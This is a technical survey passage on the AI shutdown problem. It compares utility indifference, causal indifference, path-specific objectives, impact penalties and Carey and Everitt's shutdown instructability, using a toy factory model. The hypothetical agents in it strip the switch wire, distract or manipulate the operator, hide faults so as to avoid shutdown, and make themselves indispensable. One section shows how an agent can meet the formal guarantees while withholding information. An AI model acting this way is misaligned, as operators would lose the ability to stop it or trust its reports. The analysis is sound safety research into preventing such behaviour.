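The second objection, which Taylor credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more serious. People who press a shutdown button and see nothing happen will try something else. In Taylor's example they use bombs. In the factory, let us say that the operator cuts the mains if a request fails to go through, which reduces R^N to 0. When the agent imagines do(H=1), it imagines a request that fails to go through whenever the operator wants a stop. Its scores for that term become:

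    maintain:  0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5
    distract:  0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2

Both actions leave the wire intact, so the R^S term adds nothing to either score. Stripping can score at most 5. The agent therefore distracts the operator, and its two scores are the same as those of the agent with no compensation.

The agent still has no incentive to control the request. Setting H from outside deletes the arrows into H, but the operator's wish to stop the machines now affects R^N through the mains instead. A directed path runs from D1 through that wish to the reward, so the agent has an incentive to control the wish, which a test on H alone would not detect.

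The danger grows as the backup becomes more reliable. The agent would start distracting the operator once the chance of them cutting the mains rose above about 27%. One could tell people not to use the backup when the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. It would also mean giving up one safeguard to make another work.

Taylor says that both problems also affect utility indifference. This is true of the variant with the die and a q close to 1, but the 2015 rule behaves differently in these two examples because it conditions on the absence of a request instead of imposing it. If no request has come, the operator doesn't want the agent to stop. The utility-indifferent agent therefore turns down the gambler and doesn't treat the mains as a threat, although it still strips the wire.

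Conditioning and intervening fail in opposite ways. An agent that conditions correctly infers facts about the operator from the absence of a request, and can exploit this by arranging for requests to coincide with bad news. An agent that intervenes cannot do that, but only because it ignores the connection between requests and their causes, including the operator's reasons for making them. Taylor traces both objections to the agent's disregard for almost all of the actual probability. A better solution might avoid causal counterfactuals altogether, but Taylor was unsure whether one existed.

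### Indifference and sensible betting

Bad bets turn out to be hard to avoid for any indifferent agent. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that two attractive conditions on an agent with a utility function U are incompatible:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions lead to the same probability of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
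- Weak indifference: if one action has the higher expected U given shutdown and also the higher expected U given no shutdown, the agent prefers it, whatever the two actions do to the probability of shutdown.

The first condition means that the agent handles ordinary gambles competently. The second means that it won't give up any utility to make shutdown more or less likely.

The proof uses a story about two countries at war and a courier who persuades whichever king he visits to surrender. A commenter restated it in terms of shutdown. The agent can act in a way that looks dangerous, so that people will probably shut it down, or in a way that looks safe. It can also prepare to continue, by starting long projects, or prepare to stop, by doing work that is easy to interrupt. Two of the four combinations carry a small extra penalty of 0.1.

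| Action | U if it continues | U if shut down | Chance of continuing | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look dangerous, prepare to continue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Look dangerous, prepare to stop | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Look safe, prepare to stop | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Look safe, prepare to continue | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

An agent that looks dangerous will probably have to stop, so by the betting condition it should prepare to stop (0.8 against 0.1). Looking safe while preparing to stop is better by 0.1 in both columns, so by weak indifference the agent should prefer that. But an agent that looks safe will probably continue, so by the betting condition it should prepare to continue. Looking dangerous while preparing to continue is again better by 0.1 in both columns, so the agent should prefer that, and its preferences form a circle. One can build such a circle for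 any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes, so an agent without circular preferences must violate one of the conditions.

An ordinary maximiser of U picks one of the actions worth 0.8, and would give up some utility to influence its own shutdown. A utility-indifferent agent considers only the first column of the table, so it chooses to look dangerous and prepare to continue, which has a true expected value of 0.1. A causally indifferent agent that applied U in both cases would add the first two columns and get 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. It would pick one of the two actions that score 1.0, each of which is worth 0.1. Both indifferent agents lose seven-eighths of the value they could have had.

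Audere leaves open the possibility that the shutdown problem can be solved. An agent that solves it could break one of the conditions in a limited, harmless way, and designers should look for such agents deliberately instead of being surprised each time a proposal fails.

Commenters on the post mostly dispute the conditions. One suggests that an agent with a shutdown button should care only about what happens while it is switched on, and should compare actions by their expected U in that case. The circle then disappears, because the two columns no longer count equally. Audere replies that such an agent would bet at arbitrarily poor odds that it will stay switched on. The commenter accepts this, but doesn't want an AI with a shutdown button to plan for good outcomes for itself after shutdown anyway. Audere answers that the agent would still bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody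 will press the button. The commenter has a fair point about the agent's own projects, but somebody else would have to pay if the agent lost that bet. An agent that makes no plans for the time after shutdown will also not maintain the switch wire.

Another commenter proposes tossing a coin to choose between the two actions worth 0.8. This is a sensible choice in this problem because it gives an even chance of shutdown and keeps the full expected value. However, an agent that satisfied both conditions would still have to rank the four original actions, and that ranking would still be circular.

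Others doubt that indifference is the right aim. An agent could instead want to shut down when its users want it to. Audere thinks that being able to make an agent indifferent to something could still help in designing one that accepts correction. According to another reply, an agent that also had its own reasons to keep running would try to influence what its users wanted, by being helpful or merely by seeming so.

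The most detailed reply rejects the betting condition with an example. An AI tasked with raising human intelligence can either run careful studies with people or release a virus that raises intelligence at once and makes everyone love the AI. If the chance of a shutdown request is close to zero in both cases, the betting condition implies that the AI should prefer the virus, since it brings results sooner. The commenter proposes a weighted form of causal indifference as a remedy, but that objective also favours the virus unless R^S happens to penalise it. Setting the request from outside removes any benefit the AI would get from people's new reluctance to shut it down, but the faster results still count in full.

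## Influence on the operator that arises as a side effect

In the factory, distracting the operator reduces the agent's output, so an agent that gains nothing from fewer shutdown requests leaves the operator alone. If the operator's answers to the stream of queries instead helped the agent run the machines, distraction could raise R^N to 11 rather than lower it to 8, while still reducing the chance of a request from 50% to 10%.

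| First action | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Strip | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Distract | 11 | 11 + 0 = 11 |

Both agents distract the operator, and in 40% of cases the machines keep running when the operator would otherwise have stopped them. Neither agent gains from the missing requests. The utility-indifferent agent receives 11 with or without a request, so it would still expect 11 if requests came as often as they do under maintenance. The causally indifferent agent's score doesn't depend on the real request, so neither agent has an instrumental control incentive on the request. They distract the operator for the extra output, which affects the reward through the direct arrow D1 → R, and the missing requests are a side effect.

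Indifference still helps, because it raises the output threshold at which the agent starts distracting the operator. An agent with no compensation distracts the operator whenever output under distraction is above 5, since fewer requests make up for the lost output. The causally indifferent agent does so only above 9. The utility-indifferent agent's threshold is 10, because it can already earn 10 by stripping the wire.

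The side effect is also easier to remove than a motive. Suppose the agent could send the operator the same queries during breaks, with the same output of 11 and no loss of attention. Either indifferent agent would score this harmless plan and the original equally, so a tiny bonus for the harmless plan would be enough to make the agent choose it. The uncompensated agent would expect 5.5 from the harmless plan and 9.9 from the original, so it would need a bonus of more than 4.4 units. But the designers have to know about the side effect before they can offer a bonus for avoiding it.

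### Carey and Everitt's Example 25

Carey and Everitt give a small model, Example 25 in their paper, in which both indifference methods leave the operator worse off than if the system had simply shut down. An AI system first chooses whether to manipulate its operator (D1=1) and later whether to keep running (D2=1). L is 1 if the operator prefers the system to keep running and 0 if they prefer it to stop. E determines whether manipulation would work on this occasion. L and E are both fair coin tosses. The rest of the model, with some corrections, is:

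    H  = L or (D1 and E)
    S  = D2
    U  = S × (4L − 3)
    R1 = γ·D1 + S
    R0 = −S
    R  = H·R1 + β·(1 − H)·R0

The constants γ and β are positive. R1 is the normal reward, and R0 is the shutdown reward. The term γ·D1 is a small bonus the system earns for the manipulative action itself.

Three of these lines differ from the published figure, which doesn't fit the text beside it. The figure gives H = L and (D1 or E), so that manipulation would make the operator's requests more accurate. It gives S = H, which leaves D2 without any effect. It also gives U = S × (3L − 4), which makes running harmful even when the operator wants it and puts their expected utility at −3/2. The text states −1/4, which is what one gets by swapping the 3 and the 4. (The text also mentions a worst case of −4, which fits the figure's version. With the swap it is −3.)

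At D2 the system obeys, since R1 is higher if it runs and R0 is higher if it stops. For an obedient system, the four equally likely cases are:

| L | E | Request H, no manipulation | Utility U | Request H, manipulation | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

The operator's expected utility is 1/2 without manipulation and −1/4 with it. It would be 0 if the system always shut down. All the harm comes from the last row, where the operator would be better off stopping the system but doesn't ask it to shut down.

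Under both methods, the system manipulates the operator. The utility-indifferent system maximises E[R1 | H=1], which is 1 + γ with manipulation and 1 without. The causally indifferent system maximises E[R1 | do(H=1)] + β·E[R0 | do(H=0)]. The second term is 0 because the system stops when asked, so its scores are also 1 + γ and 1. Manipulation therefore scores higher for any positive γ. If γ is 0.001, the system gains 0.001 units by manipulating the operator, who loses 0.75.

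Without indifference, a system that maximised R would expect 3/4 × (1 + γ) from manipulation and 1/2 from leaving the operator alone, so it would manipulate for any γ above −1/3, even when manipulation carried a penalty. Indifference raises that threshold to zero. Carey and Everitt's guarantees for the two methods do not cover this example, because their proofs assume that the agent's preferred first action leaves the operator vigilant, meaning that the operator asks for shutdown whenever it is needed.

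### Control, intent and impact

The test for a control incentive correctly finds none here, but that does not answer the operator's question. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the test as splitting the agent's decision into two copies, one that acts only through the variable in question and one that acts in every other way. For the indifferent agents in the altered factory, the first copy makes no difference to the reward, and all the extra output comes from the second.

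To cover side effects, Carey defines an impact incentive. It requires a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π, there is some setting ε of the random factors in which

    δ( X under π, X under π′ ) > c

In the altered factory, we can measure impact against a baseline of maintenance, with a distance of 1 if the request differs and 0 if it doesn't. On die rolls of 2 to 5, the distance is 1 because the operator would have asked for a stop under maintenance but does not ask under distraction. Distraction is the only optimal first action for either indifferent agent, so both have an impact incentive on the request. This result depends on the baseline, since the same agents have no impact when measured against a policy of always distracting the operator.

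The graphical criterion is that an impact incentive on X is possible if and only if the decision has a directed path to X and a directed path to a utility node:

    D ⇢ X   and   D ⇢ U

The second path, from the decision to a utility node, need not pass through X. The incentive requires both paths, because no policy moves X away from its baseline if the decision can't affect X, and every policy, including the baseline, is optimal if the decision can't affect any utility node. When both paths exist, the incentive arises in a model where every variable on them copies the decision, much as in the proof for control incentives.

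This criterion rarely rules out such influence in shutdown problems. Every shutdown problem has a path from D1 to H by definition, so the diagram can rule it out only if the agent's first action makes no difference to its reward. In practice, one has to work out the optimal policies and check how they affect the shutdown request.

Intent concerns why the agent prefers one policy to another. Carey's thesis distinguishes two kinds. Suppose the agent chooses π* over a worse policy π′. It has additive intent to influence X if π′ would have done at least as well as π* with the X that π* brings about. It has subtractive intent if π* would have done no better than π′ with the X that π′ brings about:

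    additive:     E[R_{X_π*}] under π′  ≥  E[R] under π*
    subtractive:  E[R_{X_π′}] under π*  ≤  E[R] under π′

Sometimes the gap closes only when several variables change at once. The agent then intends to influence each of them, provided none can be left out. The additive version is equivalent to the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, and Carey added the subtractive one. The model has to represent the agent's beliefs, which may differ from how the world works.

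The agent in the original factory, with no compensation and an output of 8 under distraction, has both kinds of intent. It would earn 8.1 from maintenance with the requests that distraction brings about, more than the 7.2 it earns from distraction. It would earn 4.0 from distraction with the requests that come under maintenance, less than the 4.5 it earns from maintenance.

The agent that runs its machines at top speed, and alarms the operator by doing so, has a control incentive on the request but neither kind of intent, because it would prefer top speed to maintenance even if its choice did not affect the requests. With the alarmed operator's requests, top speed earns 8 and maintenance would earn only 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. With the usual requests, top speed would earn 10 and maintenance earns 4.5.

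Intent has the same graphical criterion as the control incentive, a directed path D ⇢ X ⇢ U, so a diagram alone can't tell the two apart. Here is how the three concepts classify the factory's agents, with maintenance as the alternative and the baseline:

| Question about the request | Distracts, no compensation, output 8 | Top speed, no compensation | Distracts, indifferent, output 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
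| Control: does the agent's influence on it make a difference to its reward? | yes | yes | no |
| Intent: is that influence why the agent prefers this action? | yes | no | no |
| Impact: do all optimal policies change it from the baseline? | yes | yes | yes |

Carey connects intent with blame and moral responsibility. An operator who wants the machines to stop has more use for the last row, because without a request the machines keep running, whatever the agent's reasons were. Control and intent still help predict what the agent will do next. An agent that gains from the operator's silence will look for further ways to silence the operator, while one that distracts the operator by accident has no reason to.

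### Ignoring effects along chosen paths

Under causal indifference, the agent ignores the effect of its first action on the request. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this to any part of the environment that designers do not want the agent to use as a means to an end. They call such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Their examples include a user's political beliefs and the physical machinery that computes an agent's reward.

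A path-specific objective scores an action a as follows:

1. Choose a default action ā, and a policy that the agent is expected to follow afterwards.
2. Work out how the delicate variable Z would develop under the default.
3. Compute the reward that a would bring if Z developed in that way regardless of a.

The score is the expected value of the nested counterfactual R_{Z_ā} under action a. Since no path leads from the action through Z to this score, the agent has no control incentive on Z.

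In the factory, one can apply this to the request without paying any compensation. With maintenance as the default, the plain switching reward gives:

| First action | Score if distraction gives an output of 8 | Score if distraction gives an output of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Strip | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Distract | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The agent now maintains the factory and keeps the wire when the output is 8, but it still distracts the operator when the output is 11.

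The choice of default policy also affects whether the agent keeps the wire. If the designers chose distraction as the default, the agent would plan for requests in only 10% of cases. With the original output of 8, maintenance would score 8.1, distraction 7.2 and stripping 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = 8.6, so the agent would sell the wire. It keeps the wire only if the default policy leads to a request at least 20% of the time. Causal indifference avoids this dependence on the default by always giving a request full weight.

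Designers do not always know enough to simulate a default policy. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two cruder substitutes: a rule for how the delicate variable tends to change by itself, or its value at the start. Whichever designers use, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which the default depends on the agent's own policy. The agent maximises its utility as if its action had no effect on whether the shutdown button is pressed, but the probability of a press is the one its own policy produces. In one example, the agent can shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button, or destroy the button and make 9. If nobody presses the button, its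 utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, it gets 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself and 0 for making paperclips.

No single action is stable. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and the agent would then rather have shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would rather have made paperclips. The only solution is to toss a fair coin between the two. The agent then calculates that it gets 5 units on average, but it actually gets 0 every time, because people press the button only when it makes paperclips, so its action is always the wrong one for the state of the button.

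### When unintended influence is harmless

Farquhar and colleagues state that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, making a user type a folder's name before deleting it protects against accidental deletion but not against someone who wants the folder gone.

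Two experiments show how the objective performs with and without stability. In the first, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent that scores its actions as if the person stayed put takes the long route. When the researchers made this second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route.

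The researchers regard this as sensible, since the agent adapts to changes it did not seek. The same behaviour is less comforting for a shutdown request, because if something else distracts the operator, an agent that ignores its own influence on requests has no reason to get the operator's attention back.

The second experiment used a simulation in which neural networks recommend articles to users, who become more interested in the topics they see. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate. All three ways of setting the default reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Removing the incentive did not stop the drift entirely, because preferences in this simulation are not stable. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and an accurate recommender changes them faster because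 it shows each user the same topics more often.

A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but the researchers know of no general way to prove stability. They think stability is plausible for systems that designers can isolate, and for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political opinions. It is harder to defend for an operator's requests, because an operator has limited attention and ordinary work uses it up. Questions, reports and good results can make a request less likely even if the agent is not trying to prevent it. Some content might also be attractive for the same reason that it is harmful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who is most interested in the material that would radicalise them. An agent pursuing clicks then pushes the user steadily in one direction, even though it gains nothing from the change.

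### Penalising impact

Designers could address unintended influence by penalising all influence. An impact penalty grows with the distance between a variable's actual value and its baseline value. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast this with a path-specific objective. An agent with an impact penalty works to keep the variable unchanged, whereas an agent with a path-specific objective does not try to change it or preserve it.

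Suppose the causally indifferent agent in the altered factory loses λ units whenever the real request differs from what it would have been under maintenance. Distraction changes the request in 40% of cases, so distraction scores 11 − 0.4λ, and the agent returns to maintenance once λ is above 5. A penalty of that size prevents a side effect that neither indifference method could prevent.

However, the penalty adds a path from the first action through the real request to the agent's score, which creates a control incentive. With λ at 6, the agent maintains the factory and scores 9. If it maintained the factory but the requests came as they would under distraction, it would score 9 − 0.4 × 6 = 6.6. The agent now cares about the request, which indifference was meant to prevent, although it prefers to keep the requests as they were, not to have fewer.

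The penalty can still work against the operator. Suppose the agent discovers a hidden fault, and reporting it would lead the operator to request a stop in one more case out of ten. The agent would incur a penalty of 0.6 units for reporting the fault, so it keeps quiet. Without the penalty, a causally indifferent agent would have had no reason to hide the fault or to report it. Ward and colleagues raise the same objection for recommender systems, where a penalty on changes in users' preferences may lead the system to stop them from developing new interests.

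The choice of distance matters too. Comparing requests case by case requires knowing what the operator would have done in a situation that never happened. Carey points out that comparing only the overall probabilities, which experiments can measure, avoids this problem. But an agent can easily avoid a penalty of that kind while still interfering with requests. It could distract the operator, so that real requests fall to 10%, and then forge a request in four ninths of the remaining cases. Requests would again come half the time, so the agent would incur no penalty and keep its score of 11, but most of the requests would have nothing to do with what the operator wanted.

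Carey recommends path-specific objectives when designers are worried about deliberate manipulation but can accept other changes, and impact penalties when they can specify how the variable should behave and want the agent to defend it. For example, a recommender might have to protect its users from political manipulation by other people. Shutdown requests fit neither case well, because accidental changes to them can be dangerous, and how often they should occur depends on how often something goes wrong, which the designers don't know in advance.

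## What must hold for a shutdown request to protect people

An agent can pass the incentive tests, which predict what it will try to do, and still do harm. An indifferent agent may distract its operator as a side effect, and an agent with every reason to obey may have an operator who never asks it to shut down. Carey and Everitt therefore set conditions on what the agent and the operator do, whatever the agent's reasons. By their modest standard, a policy is beneficial if the human's expected utility, E[U], is at least 0, the utility of a neutral outcome.

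### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Three conditions together guarantee a beneficial policy:

    obedience:  P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1
    vigilance:  if E[U | o] < E[U_{S=0} | o], then H = 0
    caution:    E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it satisfies obedience, vigilance and caution. Obedience means that a shutdown request always leads to a shutdown, even if the operator would not normally make that request. Vigilance means that the operator requests a shutdown whenever stopping is better than letting the agent continue, as far as anyone could tell from o, which is everything the operator observes before deciding. Caution means that stopping does no net harm on average, given what the agent has already done. For both vigilance and caution, the value of stopping is U_{S=0}, the utility the human would get if the agent and anything it built were made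 to stop.

Suppose the factory's machines have a fault half the time, and the operator requests a stop exactly when they notice one. An attentive operator notices every fault and a distracted one notices a fifth of them, so they request a stop 50% and 10% of the time respectively, as before. This fault is more dangerous than the earlier one. For the operator, U is 9 if the machines run without a fault, −20 if they run with one, and 0 if they stop.

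| What the agent does first | Condition that fails | Operator's expected U |
|---|---|---|
| Maintains the factory | none | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 |
| Strips the switch wire | obedience | 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.5 |
| Distracts the operator | vigilance | 0.5 × 9 − 0.4 × 20 = −3.5 |
| Makes itself indispensable | caution | 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.5 |

In the last row, the agent has connected the town's heating to the factory, so the operator now loses 30 units if the machines stop. An attentive operator sees the fault but doesn't ask for a stop, because the loss is only 20 units if the machines keep running. The operator would have been better off if the agent had done nothing, even though the operator is vigilant and the agent would obey a request.

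A distracted operator can still be vigilant. When this operator notices nothing, the chance of a fault is 4/9, so running the machines is worth 5/9 × 9 − 4/9 × 20, or about −3.9. A vigilant operator would then ask for a stop every time, which would raise the expected U to 0. Constant requests always count as vigilance, however little the operator knows, but an operator with better information can be vigilant with fewer requests. The calculation uses the agent's real policy, so an operator who doesn't know that the agent is distracting them can fail the condition.

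### Why the three conditions are enough

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial (Proposition 6). Their proof divides the operator's possible observations into two groups. The first, A, contains those after which stopping would be better than what the agent is going to do.

1. After an observation in A, a vigilant operator asks for a stop and an obedient agent stops. The human therefore gets exactly what shutdown would have given them.
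2. After any other observation, the agent's behaviour is worth at least as much as stopping, since otherwise the observation would be in A.
3. Averaging over all observations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
4. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The argument relies on caution only in its last step. The inequality in step 3 holds even for the agent that heats the town, since −5.5 is greater than −30.

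Step 1 requires the agent to obey only the requests that actually come. Carey and Everitt call a policy "weakly shutdown instructable" if it meets this weaker requirement and the other two conditions. Suppose faults never occur on Sundays, so the operator never asks for a stop then. An agent that would ignore a Sunday request is then weakly shutdown instructable but not fully so. This does not harm the operator unless they come to have a reason to stop the machines on a Sunday.

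A policy can also be beneficial without meeting the conditions, as with the chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask.

### What a shutdown-instructable agent may still do

Obedience includes every requirement in Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition of corrigibility except the ban on manipulating or deceiving the programmers. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threatening people, deceiving them or withholding information.

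That claim is too strong, because vigilance depends on what the operator knows. Suppose a fault loses the operator 4 units instead of 20. The operator relies on the agent to report faults, but the agent reports only one in five. When there is no report, running the machines is worth 5/9 × 9 − 4/9 × 4, or about 3.2, so a vigilant operator has no reason to ask for a stop. The agent also obeys every request, and stopping does no harm, so the agent is shutdown instructable even though it avoids most shutdowns by withholding information. The operator's expected utility is 2.9 with this agent and 4.5 with one that reports every fault.

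With faults this mild, the agent could hide all of them and leave the operator with 2.5. With 20-unit faults, it could hide at most 45%, which would leave the operator no better off than with the machines off. An agent could therefore eliminate the entire benefit of running the factory by hiding faults without violating the guarantee, which ensures only a neutral outcome.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition permits other kinds of manipulation. An agent may influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about things other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to compensate. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An agent may even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

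Shutdown instructability is defined by what happens, whereas the 2015 definition is partly about what an agent attempts. Shutdown instructability is therefore easier to test, since nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises anything. It also depends on both the agent and the particular operator, so the same agent can be shutdown instructable with an engineer who understands its reports but not with a new recruit who doesn't.

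Shutdown instructability omits two of the formal desiderata from 2015. It doesn't forbid an agent from causing its own shutdown or require it to do anything useful, so an agent that always switches itself off is shutdown instructable if switching off is harmless. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, on the grounds that it might be good for an agent to encourage such a request if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

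Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if the agent stops whenever a vigilant operator would have asked it to, whether or not anyone asks. A cautious, shutdown-aligned agent is also beneficial, since the proof needs only that the agent stops after every observation in A. Shutdown alignment requires less supervision, but the agent has to know when people would want it to stop. If it can't rule out that they want it to stop, and it isn't willing to stop every time it is unsure, it has to let a vigilant operator tell it and then obey. Carey and Everitt prove a version of this for cautious agents whose decision to stop always takes effect.

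### When people change their minds

The chatbot that inverts requests is shutdown aligned, but it fails its user as soon as the user wants something else. Carey and Everitt take the idea behind this test from Alexander Turner, who suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because such agents don't get in the way if people's goals turn out to differ. Turner called this property "non-obstruction".

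In the formal version, one keeps the agent's policy fixed and changes the human's utility function, along with the way the human decides whether to ask for a stop. The policy is non-obstructive if, after every change under consideration, the human still does at least as well as they would with the agent shut down, so that E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. Theorem 14 considers all changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human is still vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before. It states that

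    a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance
      if and only if
    it is non-obstructive under every vigilance-preserving change

One direction follows from the proof of Proposition 6. A change in what people want, or in when they ask, cannot make an obedient agent disobedient, because obedience is defined by what happens when someone sets the request to "stop" from outside. Since vigilance is assumed to hold after the change, Steps 1 to 3 also apply to the changed human.

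For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct a change in the operator's values that makes a flawed policy harmful. Suppose nobody has ever had a reason to stop the factory, so the agent strips the switch wire and the operator loses nothing. Then a hospital opens next door and the operator starts asking for quiet at night, but the machines keep running. If the noise matters enough, the operator would have been better off without the agent. Similarly, if the operator fails to ask for a stop in a situation where they should, they could have values under which continuing in that situation is disastrous.

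This theorem does not require caution, because even when an agent has made itself indispensable, people are better off with it running than shut down. Michael Dennis had conjectured, in a comment on Turner's proposal, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive, and the theorem partly confirms this.

Carey and Everitt also use the theorem to justify requiring obedience and vigilance with probability one. Their construction allows arbitrarily large losses, so even a rare lapse is unacceptable under some possible values. This requirement is stricter than necessary for an operator whose possible losses are limited. For example, if the switch wire failed to carry 1% of requests, the operator of the factory with 20-unit faults would expect 4.4 units instead of 4.5.

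### What the indifference methods need

Neither indifference method contains the human's utility U, so we need further assumptions to show that they produce a shutdown-instructable agent. Carey and Everitt's Propositions 16 and 17 give these assumptions. In both, the shutdown reward R^S is 0 if the agent and everything it built stop running, and −k otherwise, where k is a penalty the designer can choose.

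| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | After every first action that the agent might favour, it can still obey the requests that come | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Vigilance | Every first action that the agent might favour leaves the operator vigilant | Every optimal policy leaves the operator vigilant once k is large enough |
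| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious once k is large enough |
| Chance of a request | Always above 0 and below 1 | No condition |
| Result for a suitable k | Weakly shutdown instructable | Shutdown instructable |

The difference in the first row comes from the compensation f, which cancels out any penalty the agent expects when it chooses its first action. The penalty therefore affects only the choice at D2, and the utility-indifferent agent in the original factory strips the wire whether k is 4 or 4 million. Designers cannot steer the agent away from such a first action, so they must assume it never prefers one.

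(The result requires the agent to receive R^S + f after a request. With the R^N + f printed in Carey and Everitt's algorithm, an agent that had maintained the factory would get 18 for running on after a request and 9 for stopping.)

Under causal indifference, the penalty counts in full when the agent chooses its first action. Let η be the largest expected R^N, positive or negative, that any policy yields when someone sets H to 1. Let p be the chance that a disobedient policy fails to stop when someone sets H to 0. Then the scores satisfy

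    disobedient policy:  score ≤ η − k × p
    obedient policy:     score ≥ −η

so every obedient policy beats the disobedient one if k is above 2η/p. One obedient policy is therefore enough, because a large penalty makes the agent prefer it to anything disobedient. In the factory, η is 10 and stripping the wire always prevents a stop, so any k above 20 is sufficient. (A k just above 1 would also do.) If an action made the machines fail to stop only 1% of the time, the formula would call for a k above 2,000. A single k can cover every disobedient policy because the model has finitely many of them, and so a smallest p.

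But requiring even one obedient policy is demanding, because obedience means stopping with probability one and any real wire has some chance of failing. If maintenance cannot reduce that chance to zero, Proposition 17 does not apply, although a large penalty still leads the agent to maintain the wire.

Utility indifference gives only the weaker form of obedience because the agent's reward depends only on requests that might really come. An agent that never receives a request on a Sunday, for example, has no reason to prepare a response to one. Under causal indifference, the reward depends on hypothetical requests on every day, so the agent also has a reason to prepare for a Sunday request.

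Both propositions have to assume vigilance because nothing in either objective rewards the agent for keeping its operator informed. In the version of the factory where distraction raises output to 11, both kinds of agent distract the operator, whatever the penalty. With 20-unit faults, the distracted operator is no longer vigilant and has an expected value of −3.5. Both propositions also assume caution, so obedience is the only one of the three conditions that the indifference methods themselves bring about. Utility indifference does so only if the agent hasn't already made obedience impossible.

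### Making the conditions into constraints

Carey and Everitt propose a more direct method, which they call constrained optimisation. The agent may maximise any reward R, but only over policies that meet the three conditions:

    maximise    E[R]
    subject to  P(the operator is vigilant) = 1
                P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1
                E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

By Proposition 19, this yields a shutdown-instructable policy whenever one exists, which follows directly from the definition. In the factory where distraction raises output to 11, the obedience constraint rules out stripping the wire. With 20-unit faults, the vigilance constraint rules out distraction, so the agent maintains the factory even though distraction would earn it more. With 4-unit faults, it may still distract the operator.

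The constraints also set no limit on what the agent must give up to meet them, although Soares and colleagues had warned against making unlimited sacrifices to preserve shutdown behaviour. The agent would have to give up whatever it took to gain the last fraction of a percent of reliability, and if perfect reliability were unattainable, it would have no permissible policy.

Carey and Everitt themselves raise a more basic objection, which is that the definitions of vigilance and caution contain U, the human's true utility function. Designers want a shutdown button because they can't write U down correctly. If they could, they might as well build an agent that maximises it, and people would have much less need to give instructions. A method that takes U as an input therefore doesn't satisfactorily solve the shutdown problem.

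Carey and Everitt argue that people can work towards vigilance and caution without full knowledge of human values, and that the definitions show what such methods must achieve. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of an agent's plan, designers could train the agent to explain the plan's consequences, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. To support caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but the agent must understand what shutdown means. Pulling the plug may be dangerous if the agent runs an electricity network, and useless if it has outsourced its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of the theorem's requirements, and leave the question of which come close enough to future work.

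This reply concedes that nobody can run the algorithm as written, but the constraints need only rough bounds on U, which weakens the objection. Suppose the designers know that a fault harms the operator by no more than 20 units, but not the exact figure. If they use 20 in the vigilance constraint, the agent will not distract the operator, and the operator is safe whatever the true figure. Overestimating the harm from running can only add to the situations in which the operator has to ask for a stop, though the agent may have to avoid some harmless actions. An agent that maximised U would need more than such a bound, because it would have to know how much good each action does. The designers must still have thought of each kind of harm, since a bound on the harm from faults does not cover noise at night.

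### Five scores in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five separate scores. In order of priority, they cover deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights on the scores are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer.

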